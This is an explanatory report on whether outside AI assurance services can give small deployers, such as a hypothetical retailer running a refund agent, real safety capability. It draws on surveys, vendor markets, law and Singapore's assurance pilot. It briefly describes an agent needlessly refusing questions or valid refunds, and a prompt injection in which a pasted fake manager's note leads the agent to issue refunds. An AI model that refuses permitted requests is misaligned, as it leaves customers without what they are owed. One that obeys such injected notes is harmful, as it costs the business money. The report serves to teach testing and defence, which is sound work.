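# Can third-party assurance markets give small AI deployers real safety capability?

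## Small AI deployers and what safety capability means

AI assurance means producing evidence about whether an AI system, or the organisation running it, meets stated expectations, and giving that evidence to someone who relies on it. The largest AI companies employ teams for this. A shop, clinic, school or local council that uses AI usually has no such team, and outside firms offer to do the work. These firms make up a small part of the British assurance market, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) valued at about £1 billion in 2024.

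A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model, while a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. Here, a small deployer is one with no dedicated AI testing or safety staff, and headcount is only a rough guide to that. Such an organisation lacks safety capability, which is the ability to identify what can go wrong with an AI system, detect it, fix it, watch for its return and respond to incidents.

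A hypothetical online kitchenware retailer with 40 employees has bought a customer-service agent built around another company's language model. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and writes a reply. It handles 10,000 conversations a month and can issue refunds without human approval. The operations manager chose the product, an IT contractor connected it to the order database, and four customer-service staff take over the conversations it hands off. None of them has tested an AI system.

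### Who does the checking, and what the services are called

In first-party assurance, a company checks itself, as when the retailer reads a sample of its own agent's conversations or the developer publishes its own test scores. In second-party assurance, a customer checks a supplier, for instance by sending it a security questionnaire. In third-party assurance, a paid firm independent of both developer and deployer does the checking. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would admit a colleague from another department, but a 40-person shop has no such department, so its third party is always someone it pays.

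That firm may sell several different things. One is an evaluation, which runs the system on a set of test cases, such as 300 written refund requests with the correct decision attached to each, and scores the results. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, calls this kind of test a benchmark in Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, an advocacy piece that draws on interviews with deployers and assurers. She wants to reserve "evaluation" for work that also defines what "good" means for the use in question and turns the results into something that engineers, lawyers and managers can act on.

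In red teaming, testers try to make the agent fail, without a preset list of correct answers. They might pose as a customer whose parcel never came, or paste in a fake note from the shop's manager. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a written conclusion. The criteria might include whether the retailer keeps logs and has someone responsible for the agent. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. In accreditation, a separate body confirms that the assurer is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service, and the retailer would not deal with it.

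People in the trade use these terms inconsistently. Kim and colleagues treat an audit as one element of assurance. In their account, audits check a system's outcomes for breaches of rules, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the process that produced the system, runs throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this an audit. The term "process certification" can also mislead. In the UK government's roadmap, it means a quality mark for the methods an assurer uses, such as its procedure for testing bias, so the retailer learns nothing about its own agent from such a mark. A buyer has to ask what the assurer will run, read and record.

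### The five tasks

No standard staffing figures exist for small deployers, so the estimates below are rough ones for the retailer.

Identifying hazards means listing what could go wrong. This takes someone who knows the business (which products attract dishonest returns, what consumer law requires) and someone who knows how language models fail. They need to see the agent's written instructions, its permissions and the documents it draws on. Two or three days of work would be a decent start for a single agent. They also need to review the list whenever the agent is given a new power.

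To detect failures, the firm has to find actual cases among 10,000 conversations a month. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 333 hours a month, or two full-time jobs. Reading a random sample of 200 would take less than seven hours, but the sample could miss rare failures. If the agent mishandles one conversation in 200, or 50 a month, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The firm therefore needs test cases that concentrate on refunds, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs (and whose scores somebody must then check). It also needs complete logs and a test copy of the agent in which refunds move no money.

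Fixing a simple fault takes authority more than expertise. Someone must be able to edit the agent's instructions, refund limits and policy documents, and must have a contact at the vendor for everything else. Lowering a limit takes ten minutes, but waiting for a vendor can take months. The firm must also confirm that the fix works, because a new sentence in the instructions can correct one failure and cause another. This is the step a busy firm is most likely to skip.

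The agent's behaviour can change even if the retailer changes nothing, for example when the vendor moves to a newer model or customers ask different questions in December. For as long as the agent runs, monitoring takes perhaps an hour a week of one person's time, automatic alerts on a few numbers such as refunds per thousand conversations, and advance notice from the vendor of any change to the model. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai Health System, told Fathom that AI agents call for "a completely new set of continuous controls", because checks before launch rely on a product giving the same output every time.

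Responding to an incident means switching off the agent's ability to issue refunds at nine on a Sunday night, working out which customers the fault affected, correcting their accounts, and telling a regulator if personal data leaked. Preparing the plan takes a day, and the main expense is keeping somebody available to carry it out. At 10,000 conversations a month, the agent handles about 14 an hour around the clock. If a fault starts at six on Friday evening and nobody responds until nine on Monday morning, the agent will have handled more than 800 conversations with the fault.

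All five depend on access to information about the system, which both assurance firms and deployers can lack. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often cannot get the information they need. Clients may worry about confidentiality or not know what to hand over. The retailer also never had the model's training data or access to its internal workings, so it cannot share them with an assurance firm.

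### Where a bad refund comes from

A failure may start in the model, in the firm's own data and settings, or in how staff use the system. The retailer and the cases below are hypothetical.

| Origin | Example | What the retailer can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The agent acts on a fake manager's note that a customer pastes into the chat | Its choice of product; the limits it places around the model | The model's training; often, the timing of updates |
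| Data and settings | A superseded 60-day returns policy sits in the same folder as the current 30-day one; refunds have no upper limit | Nearly all of it | Settings that the vendor does not expose |
| Staff use | Employees approve flagged refunds without opening the conversation | Training, workload, who approves what | The general tendency to trust a machine's suggestion |

Dave Garland, a property-technology investor whom Fathom interviewed, complains that vendors rely on the reputation of the model underneath their product. He compares this to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable, when the steering wheel is faulty. The comparison applies to the retailer because even good test results from the model's developer cannot show that the wrong returns policy is in the folder.

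A fault does not have to be fixed where it starts, though. The retailer cannot train the model to resist a forged note, but it can have ordinary software reject any refund above £50, or any refund on an order with no recorded return, whatever the model writes. A firm with no machine-learning staff can therefore control much of the model's risk, provided somebody there knows the option exists. Adding a human approver helps less than one might expect. Nadkarni warns of automation bias, where people accept a machine's output too readily, and of alert fatigue, where they stop reading the warnings, and both grow with volume.

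### How many small organisations are in this position

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found higher rates, with 51% of small businesses (10 to 49 employees) and 82% of large ones using AI. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), a survey for the OECD, found that 61% of small and medium-sized enterprises in twelve countries used it.

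Much of the difference between these estimates comes from how the surveys were done. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks. The British survey counts any use, including free tools, among firms that handle digitised data. The OECD team reached its roughly 2,000 respondents through online platforms and warns that they do not represent small firms in general. It seems fair to estimate that between a fifth and a half of firms the retailer's size use AI.

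Very little of that use resembles a refund agent. Bianchini and colleagues class 76% of the AI users in their sample as novices, who apply off-the-shelf tools to isolated tasks. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) surveyed nearly 700 British firms and found that about one in ten had a system tailored to its operations. In the UK government's data survey, 6% of small businesses used customer-service chatbots, against 21% of large ones, and chatbots that can move money must be rarer still. Part of the retailer's problem is that it is ahead of its peers and so has few of them to copy.

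The surveys cover policies and roles more than testing, so policies and roles have to serve as proxies for it. Among AI users in the same British survey, 17% of small businesses had a formal written AI policy, compared with 56% of large ones. In wholesale and retail, the figure was 2%. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* reports that a third or fewer of small and medium-sized businesses using generative AI train staff, set internal guidelines or look into the legal issues.

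In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 84% of AI-using businesses reported at least some human checking of outputs. In follow-up interviews, however, whoever had used the tool usually did the checking, and only a few firms had a set procedure. Such checking is adequate for a blog post that its author reads before publishing, but it gives no protection when a chatbot conversation ends in a refund before any employee has seen it.

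Cyber security, an older discipline with similar tasks, gives some idea of who would do AI safety work at a small firm. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) interviewed the person each firm named as most responsible for security. In small businesses this was most often a general office manager (26%), and very few firms named someone in an IT role. Small businesses were more likely than large ones to use an external security provider (64% against 42%). Among businesses of all sizes that were using or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it.

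The same survey has a rough counterpart to each of the five tasks. It found that 41% of small businesses had assessed their cyber risks in the previous year. Among businesses of all sizes, 18% had carried out a vulnerability audit, 34% had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, 48% did some logging or monitoring, and 25% had a formal incident response plan. The AI equivalents are probably no more common.

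### Three possible answers

Small firms already buy much of their technical protection from outside. Buying AI assurance could have one of three effects on their safety capability. It may substitute for in-house competence, so that a firm with no tester ends up about as safe as a firm with one. It may complement that competence, helping mainly when someone inside the firm can use it. Or it may produce checkbox compliance, where the firm meets a standard's formal requirements without gaining the protection they are meant to bring.

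A simple formula separates them. Let *F* be the harmful failures a firm avoids in a year. Let *B* be 1 if it buys assurance and 0 if not, and let *C* be its in-house competence, from 0 for none to 1 for a skilled tester. Then

*F* = *bB* + *cC* + *dBC*

Here *b* is the effect of the purchase at a firm with no competence of its own, *c* is the effect of competence without the purchase, and *d* is the extra effect of having both. If the purchase substitutes for competence, *b* is large and close to *c*, and *d* is zero or negative. If the two are complements, *b* is small and *d* is clearly positive. Under checkbox compliance, *b* and *d* are both near zero, however many certificates the firm holds.

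Substitution would mean that the retailer's wrong refunds fall from 50 a month to a handful after the assurer's visit and stay there through the vendor's next model update, without the shop hiring anyone. If the shop acted on a finding only after appointing someone who understood it, that would be evidence for complementarity. Checkbox compliance would mean that the shop gets a badge for its website while wrong refunds continue at 50 a month.

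Real evidence is usually less clear, because careful firms are more likely to buy assurance, so comparing buyers with non-buyers makes it look more effective than it is. It is better to compare the same firms before and after they buy, or to study cases where a client or an insurer forced the purchase. A firm's motive for buying assurance is a poor guide to its value, since even a purchase made to satisfy clients can reveal a real fault. One small firm told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, purely because clients kept asking. A medium-sized firm valued the process of getting the more demanding version because it exposed gaps that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

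The answer may also vary by task. An assurer could fully replace the tester the retailer lacks in a one-off search for failures, but still be no help if the retailer's AI system fails on a Sunday night.

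## What is sold, at what price, and why small firms buy it

The kitchenware retailer would find roughly five kinds of seller offering to test its refund agent, though the boundaries between them are loose. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts vendors into four categories and notes that many work in several.

| Seller | Examples | What the buyer receives | Price |
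|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation services and software | Resaro, Promptfoo | Scores, and the test cases that the system failed | Promptfoo: free up to 10,000 probes (single test inputs) a month |
| Red-teaming vendors | Alice, Mindgard, Enkrypt AI | A record of the attacks that worked, often with suggested fixes | Enkrypt AI: free, $149 or $1,499 a month |
| Audit and certification bodies | BSI, Schellman | An audit report, and a certificate if the client passes | Usually by quotation |
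| Compliance-automation platforms | Vanta, Drata | Software that collects the policies, logs and records an auditor will ask for | Usually by quotation |
| Consultancies | Deloitte, PwC | Advice, risk assessments, draft policies, training | Usually by quotation |

BSI, the British standards body, is an example of the overlap. It certifies organisations and also sells tests of an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets.

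Published prices are scarce. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison page that relies on vendors' own statements, covers six commercial red-teaming vendors, and only Enkrypt AI posts its rates. Suppose each of the retailer's 50 wrong refunds a month costs it £30. At about $1.30 to the pound, Enkrypt AI's $149 plan covers its cost if it leads to four fewer wrong refunds a month, and the $1,499 plan does so if it leads to 39 fewer. These figures exclude the staff time needed to act on the results.

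When the software is free, nearly all the cost is staff time. Promptfoo is a command-line program and code library for developers. Its free allowance would let the retailer run 300 refund cases 33 times a month, but somebody has to write the cases, connect the program to a test copy of the agent and decide which failures matter. The IT contractor could probably connect it, but the other two tasks need the operations manager, the only person who knows which refunds the shop should have paid.

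If the retailer pays for people instead of software, they might still not examine its agent. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a government study of the British market, cites research by the country's digital regulators. They found that larger providers tended to sell audits of a system's whole life cycle with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended towards more hands-off audits of governance. If the retailer can afford only a small provider, it may get a review of its policies and job descriptions.

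How long the work takes is even harder to find out in advance. In an older market, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey cited by the UK government. An AI agent could change several times in that period. Many firms opted out of the scheme because of the cost.

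### What the British market figures count

DSIT's estimate for the British assurance market in 2024, £1.01 billion, measures gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in to produce it. It covers 524 firms with an estimated 12,572 employees. Few of those firms resemble an outside tester whom the retailer might hire:

- 225 are AI developers.
- 182 are diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services.
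- 84 are specialised AI assurance companies.
- 33 are adopters of AI that do assurance in-house.

The government's 2025 roadmap also mentions "161 UK-based assurance firms" and attributes the number to the same 2024 analysis. The number does not match any of the four groups or any combination of them. It may be a count of firms with headquarters in Britain, but the roadmap does not explain it.

The number of specialists is the closest available count of third-party assurers, but it overstates the supply of independent testing because a specialist may sell only software or training. Specialists make up 16% of the firms and contribute about £0.36 billion of the value added, or about £4.3 million each. Their number has grown quickly from 17 in a 2023 government study, although some of the increase could come from a different counting method.

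DSIT suggests that developers are major buyers of assurance and also the largest group of suppliers, partly because they already have information about their models that outsiders struggle to get. But in DSIT's focus groups, members of the public said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated AI developer.

The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms were used to outside checks long before they had AI. Red-teaming firms target leading AI developers. Alice, which raised $140 million in August 2026, tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, according to Dina's *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* (2026). A shop with one AI agent and a few hundred pounds to spend is an unusual client for such firms.

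### Larger companies have bought many of the testers

Other companies have bought several of the best-known testing firms. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight acquisitions of AI security start-ups within 18 months, for a total of about $2.5 billion, though several of the prices are estimates. Some of those start-ups mainly sell protection. The table below covers firms that sell testing or red teaming, alone or with other products.

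The buyers in the deals up to March 2026 confirmed their purchases on their own web pages: Cisco, Palo Alto Networks (2025), F5 (2025), Check Point, Zscaler (2025) and OpenAI (2026). The evidence for the later deals comes from press reports: SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026), Dina's *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500': Haize Labs sold* (2026) and Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026).

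| Testing firm | Buyer | Date | Price in Forrester's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | October 2024 | About $500 million |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | $650 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Completed September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Agreed September 2025, since completed | About $300 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Not listed |
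| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026, since completed | Not listed |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | Not listed |
| Haize Labs | Beacon | September 2026 | Not listed |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Announced November 2026 | Not listed |

How an acquisition affects a testing tool's independence depends on the buyer. OpenAI is building Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. If the retailer's agent uses an OpenAI model and the contractor tests it with Promptfoo, the testing tool now belongs to the model's developer. This matters less because anyone can read Promptfoo's code and the retailer chooses its own test cases. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the software open source and keep supporting other companies' models. Agent Security Index lists a release from late October 2026 that was still under an open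 licence.

Security companies are independent of the model's developer, but they also sell remedies. F5 introduced a red-teaming product and a guardrail product (software that filters what goes into and comes out of a model) when it completed the CalypsoAI deal. Check Point describes Lakera's product as the same combination. A company that sells both gains from reporting a fault that its filter can block, but not from reporting an outdated returns policy that the retailer can delete for free. Dave Garland, the property-technology investor, similarly complained to Fathom that when you ask a large vendor what safe AI looks like, the answer nearly always involves buying more of its platform. This doesn't prove that any of these firms slants its reports, but a small buyer without a tester would struggle to notice if one did.

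The effect on prices is hard to judge because few were public beforehand. Enkrypt AI still posted its rates three months after Anaconda bought it. Forrester expects AI testing to reach customers inside security platforms they already use, and advises them to ask whether it will be bundled or sold separately. Bundling could help the retailer if its outside IT provider already runs one of these platforms. But F5 announced the CalypsoAI deal as a way to bring guardrails "to large enterprises", and a platform aimed at such customers is unlikely to be priced for a shop.

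Small firms could also benefit indirectly from the Haize Labs purchase. Beacon intends to apply the start-up's red teaming to 45 software companies. If one of them supplied the retailer's agent, the retailer would benefit without buying any tests itself, although the tests would then come from the vendor's side.

### What the law requires of a small deployer

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* in March 2026. The paper lists regulation, liability and market expectations as the reasons organisations buy independent assurance. Regulation is the weakest of these reasons for the retailer.

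The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring people for credit. A deployer of such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, such as a state school or a local council, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use the system. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A refund agent is not on the high-risk list. The Act requires the company that provides the chatbot, rather than the deployer, to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

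These rules also create less work for outside assurers than they might seem to. For most uses on the high-risk list, the Act lets the system's provider carry out the compulsory conformity assessment itself, and the deployer does not have to commission one at all. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, expects these assessments to produce "hard demand". Wahl writes for Armilla, which insures AI risks and would gain from a larger assurance market.

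Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has since amended and delayed it. The law covers consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so it would not apply to the refund agent either, and it does not require deployers to hire an outside auditor. New York City does require an independent bias audit, but only for automated hiring tools. Britain has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators and on data protection and consumer law. DSIT found that some British buyers of assurance look to the EU and New York rules because Britain lacks clear rules of its own.

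Laws that do require outside audits tend to cover the largest developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. This could make it harder for small deployers to hire auditors, since a frontier developer can outbid a shop for an auditor's time. British assurance firms, especially smaller ones, have already told the UK government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. The effect on small deployers depends on how far the skills overlap, and checking a frontier developer's safety procedures is a fairly different job from checking a refund agent's returns policy. Compulsory audits might also train people who later work for smaller clients.

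### Liability, customers and missing skills

Liability gives the retailer a more direct reason to care. As Fathom points out, a consumer harmed by an AI system's mistake sues the company whose name is on the product, not the model's developer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Garland advises asking any vendor that claims its system is foolproof whether it will underwrite the risk, but a 40-person shop has little power to make the vendor agree. Insurers might one day reward assurance with lower premiums, though Wahl reports that most policies do not yet mention AI.

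The customers who press firms for assurance are mainly businesses. A corporate buyer often sends a supplier a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and a certificate answers many of the questions at once. Households don't send questionnaires, and the people in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark. They did not always want more detail. If the retailer began supplying a hotel chain, it might need a certificate even though the safety of its agent had not changed.

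An organisation may also buy assurance because it lacks the expertise to test its own systems. In 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) found that organisations with strong technical staff mostly tested their own systems. One intelligence body bought outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. Organisations with less expertise were more likely to leave most of the testing to contractors. For example, the police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

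Buyers would behave this way if purchased assurance could substitute for competence, but their behaviour does not show that it can, because the interviews covered who did the testing and not how many failures it prevented. These buyers also differ from small deployers. A police force has procurement staff, a budget and courts that may scrutinise its evidence, whereas the retailer's operations manager would have to choose the assurer, brief it and read the report between other jobs.

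### Whether more demand would help

People in the assurance trade often argue that weak demand holds the market back. Assurers told Fathom that work is intermittent and follows no common standard, which makes it hard to sustain a business. With steadier work they could hire, specialise and reuse their tests, and prices might fall. DSIT estimates that potential spending exceeds the market's current turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. That range is too wide to plan around, but even its lower end is large compared with today's market.

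Few deployers buy assurance. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account of a workshop that Partnership on AI ran with the National Physical Laboratory, Pratt attributes this to unclear regulation, low awareness of what assurers offer, fear of exposing proprietary systems and limited knowledge of the risks. Low demand was one of the biggest gaps in the field according to 52% of attendees. When asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The attendees were assurance experts, researchers, policymakers and practitioners, and some would profit from a law that required their services.

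Price is missing from Pratt's list and from the five barriers that Wahl draws from the Partnership on AI report, but for a small deployer it must rank near the top. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, for which Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in developing economies, reports that access to a closed model for testing can alone cost thousands of dollars, and that adapting tests to local conditions can take months. The retailer is in a richer country but has a similar problem, since it has only one agent over which to spread the cost of a tailored test.

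The reply to the demand argument is that firms will buy only the paperwork they are asked for. A firm that needs a certificate to satisfy a questionnaire wants to pass cheaply and has no reason to pay extra for an assurer who finds more faults. Garland describes the result as a badge from a boutique firm that has rubber-stamped a constrained demonstration, and calls it marketing.

Some of the evidence on what firms buy supports this. DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most users of assurance seek it to protect their reputation. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits and only 35% with red teaming. Assurers at Pratt's workshop said that clients requested monitoring after deployment least often, yet the retailer needs it for as long as its agent runs. Spending more on assurance in the same proportions would still leave that need unmet.

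Outside pressure can help, since even the Cyber Essentials certificates that clients demand have exposed real weaknesses. How much it helps depends on what evidence the client, law or insurer requires. A firm can use a template to answer "do you have an AI policy?", but it is harder to supply last month's failure rate on refund tests and the date of the last fix without doing the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the related argument that organisations would need shared definitions and practices before market incentives could replace regulation, as Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reported in 2025.

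The assurance a small firm buys also depends on who bears the loss when its agent makes a mistake. If the retailer's agent pays a refund it should have refused, the shop loses money and has a reason to hire someone to find the fault. But the customer bears the loss when the agent refuses a refund they were owed, and many customers will not complain. A retailer that buys assurance only to protect its own accounts could therefore ask for tests for wrongly paid refunds and never commission tests for wrongly refused ones.

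## How an outside evaluation of an AI application works

An outside evaluation is a joint project between a tester and a client. They agree on what to test and which failures matter, build test cases, run them on a copy of the system, score the replies, compare the score with a pass mark and write a report. If the kitchenware retailer hired a tester, the tester would bring software and experience with other chatbots, but the retailer would have to supply information specific to its shop, including the correct answers to the test questions.

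The most complete public record of such projects comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the government's digital agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to contain a language model or a similar model that also handles images, and had to be live or heading for launch. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers had to examine the whole application, and checking only the underlying model or the client's paperwork did not count.

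Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users. Twelve served employees and five served outsiders. A person reviewed or acted on the output in 12 cases, and only three applications used a language model to direct an agent's steps. The retailer's agent would have been unusual in this group because it serves the public and pays refunds without approval.

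IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a standing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025 according to the OECD's *Policy Navigator*. Its terms, set out in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), are much the same as the pilot's, except that each new application must teach the organisers something new. By May 2026 the foundation counted 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories. That total seems to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. One of the newer applications is a shop's customer-service chatbot, which is simpler than the refund agent because it answers only from approved FAQs.

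These participants are not typical deployers. They volunteered after a call for expressions of interest, according to the timeline in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*. Many were large, such as Standard Chartered, the drug company MSD and the operator of Changi Airport, although a volunteer-run fact-checking service and a start-up also took part.

Test results stayed confidential between client and tester, and the organisers did not ask to see them. The public record covers how testers worked and how long they took, but not how many faults they found or whether anyone fixed them. It therefore cannot be used to estimate *b*, the number of harmful failures that a firm with no competence of its own avoids by buying assurance.

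### Deciding what to test

During scoping, the two sides agree on what counts as the system. For the retailer, that means the vendor's model, the agent's written instructions, the returns folder, the link to the order database and the ability to issue refunds. If they left out the folder, the tests would miss the outdated 60-day policy in it. Only the retailer can list these parts, say who can change each one and get the vendor's consent if the contract restricts outside testing.

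Next they choose which risks to test for. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris told the pilot's organisers that running tests is easy but "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results" is hard. Some pairs began with a long published list of AI risks and narrowed it down. Others, including those that tested a public-facing chatbot for Changi Airport and another from the Malaysian supplier Fourtitude, began with what the client and its users stood to lose. The AI Verify Foundation found that the second approach was often faster, though the client may later have to justify leaving out other risks.

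A small firm can check its own list of risks against a published one. IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for testing LLM-based applications for safety and reliability* covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and weakness against hostile messages. The draft IMDA put out for consultation alongside the pilot's results left out biased decisions. From this list, the retailer would see that its agent might give one customer another's address. But the list covers wrongly paying out money only as a kind of inaccuracy, so the retailer would have to add that risk itself.

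The retailer would also have to ask for tests of both wrongly paid and wrongly refused refunds, because an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score on a test for wrongly paid ones. Changi Airport had its chatbot tested for over-refusal, which means declining questions it has the information to answer. When the testing firm Verify AI examined an insurer's road-safety chatbot, many of the apparent errors were refusals of reasonable questions, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025). A tester can measure either kind of failure, but only the retailer can decide how many wrongly refused customers it would accept to prevent one wrongly paid refund.

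### Building the test cases

A test case for the refund agent contains a customer's message, an order record and the correct decision. For example, a customer asks for a refund on an unused frying pan that arrived 34 days ago. The written limit is 30 days, but perhaps the shop has always allowed a week's grace, or the courier lost the first parcel. A tester can write a hundred such messages in an afternoon, but only the operations manager can say which decisions are correct.

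This is the main reason pilot testers rarely used standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. No public benchmark contains the retailer's returns policy, for example. Testers ran benchmarks on five of the 17 applications, mostly to check for general problems such as toxic content or insecure code. After testing a Singapore health chatbot, the firm AIDX concluded that fixed or universal test sets do not capture how real applications behave (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025).

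Testers used three other sources of test data more often. They simulated unusual but innocent users in ten cases, wrote tests specific to the application or took them from its records in nine, and used red teaming in seven. Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common problem in the pilot.

A client can make this much easier by supplying examples. Fourtitude gave AIDX 68 sample prompts on religious, racial, cultural and general safety topics in Malaysia, and AIDX altered each in ten ways to produce 680 more. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that the samples cut preparation time and made the tests more relevant. The retailer has a better source, its agent's real conversations. Someone would need to remove names and addresses, choose a varied sample and note what the agent should have done in each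 one.

Generating the cases automatically is cheaper, but the test can inherit errors from its source documents. Verify AI split the insurer's 200-page road-safety document into pieces, had a language model write questions about each piece, and checked the chatbot's answers against the text. If a tester used this method on the retailer's returns folder, some questions would come from the old 60-day policy. The test would then count a refund on day 45 as correct, and the agent would pass because it relied on the same outdated document.

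### Running the tests

The tester works on a copy of the agent, which has to behave like the live one. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to reproduce the system's memory and its connections to other software, and to isolate the tests from live services. For the retailer, this means a database of made-up orders and a refund function that records each payment without making it. Only the retailer's IT contractor, with the vendor's help, can set this up.

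Most testers in the pilot sent their messages automatically through an API (a connection that lets one program exchange data with another). The developer of Changi Airport's chatbot took about a week to build, test and document the link to one tester's platform (AI Verify Foundation, *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails*, 2025). Impress.ai, whose hiring agent went through the sandbox, reports that it had not designed some features with outside testing in mind, and that its team and the tester's worked hard just to restart conversations from the same point (*SAVOS featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies*).

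Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so one run shows little about how a model handles that message. Vulcan, a firm that tested a Thai bank's internal assistant, repeated identical prompts in separate sessions to catch intermittent failures, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*. If the refund agent mishandles a particular request one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and five runs will miss it 59% of the time. Repeats make sense for the few cases where a failure would be serious. To estimate how often the agent fails overall, testers learn more from the same effort by running new cases.

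Testers can also check the steps inside an application. Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up care. Its tester, SoftServe, first compared the final recommendation with a doctor's. It then checked the facts the model had extracted and ran them through the official guideline's decision tree using ordinary code.

The same approach would suit the refund agent. One check would test whether the agent found the right order and delivery date. Another would apply the current policy in ordinary code and compare the result with the agent's decision. If the date is right but the decision is wrong, the contractor can look for the fault in the returns folder or the agent's instructions before blaming the vendor. This works only if the system logs its intermediate steps, and the lack of such detail hampered testers in four of the pilot's 17 cases.

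### Scoring the replies

Ordinary software can score part of the retailer's test without any judgement, by comparing the refund the agent issued with the refund it should have issued. The wording of a reply is harder to score. A reply can misstate the returns policy, promise something the shop doesn't offer or insult a customer, and no simple rule will catch every case.

For such questions, testers use human reviewers, an LLM judge or both. Most pairs in the pilot used each method, though the pilot's report gives inconsistent figures. Its text lists 14 cases with LLM judges and 13 with human reviewers, while its table reverses the two numbers. The foundation considers LLM judges necessary because people cannot read enough replies, but it advises clients to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts and to keep checking for silent failures.

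At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI ran about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic and built three automated judges. One split each reply into claims and checked whether the airport's information supported each claim. The other two checked for toxic language and needless refusals. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their decisions matched the criteria the airport and the tester had discussed.

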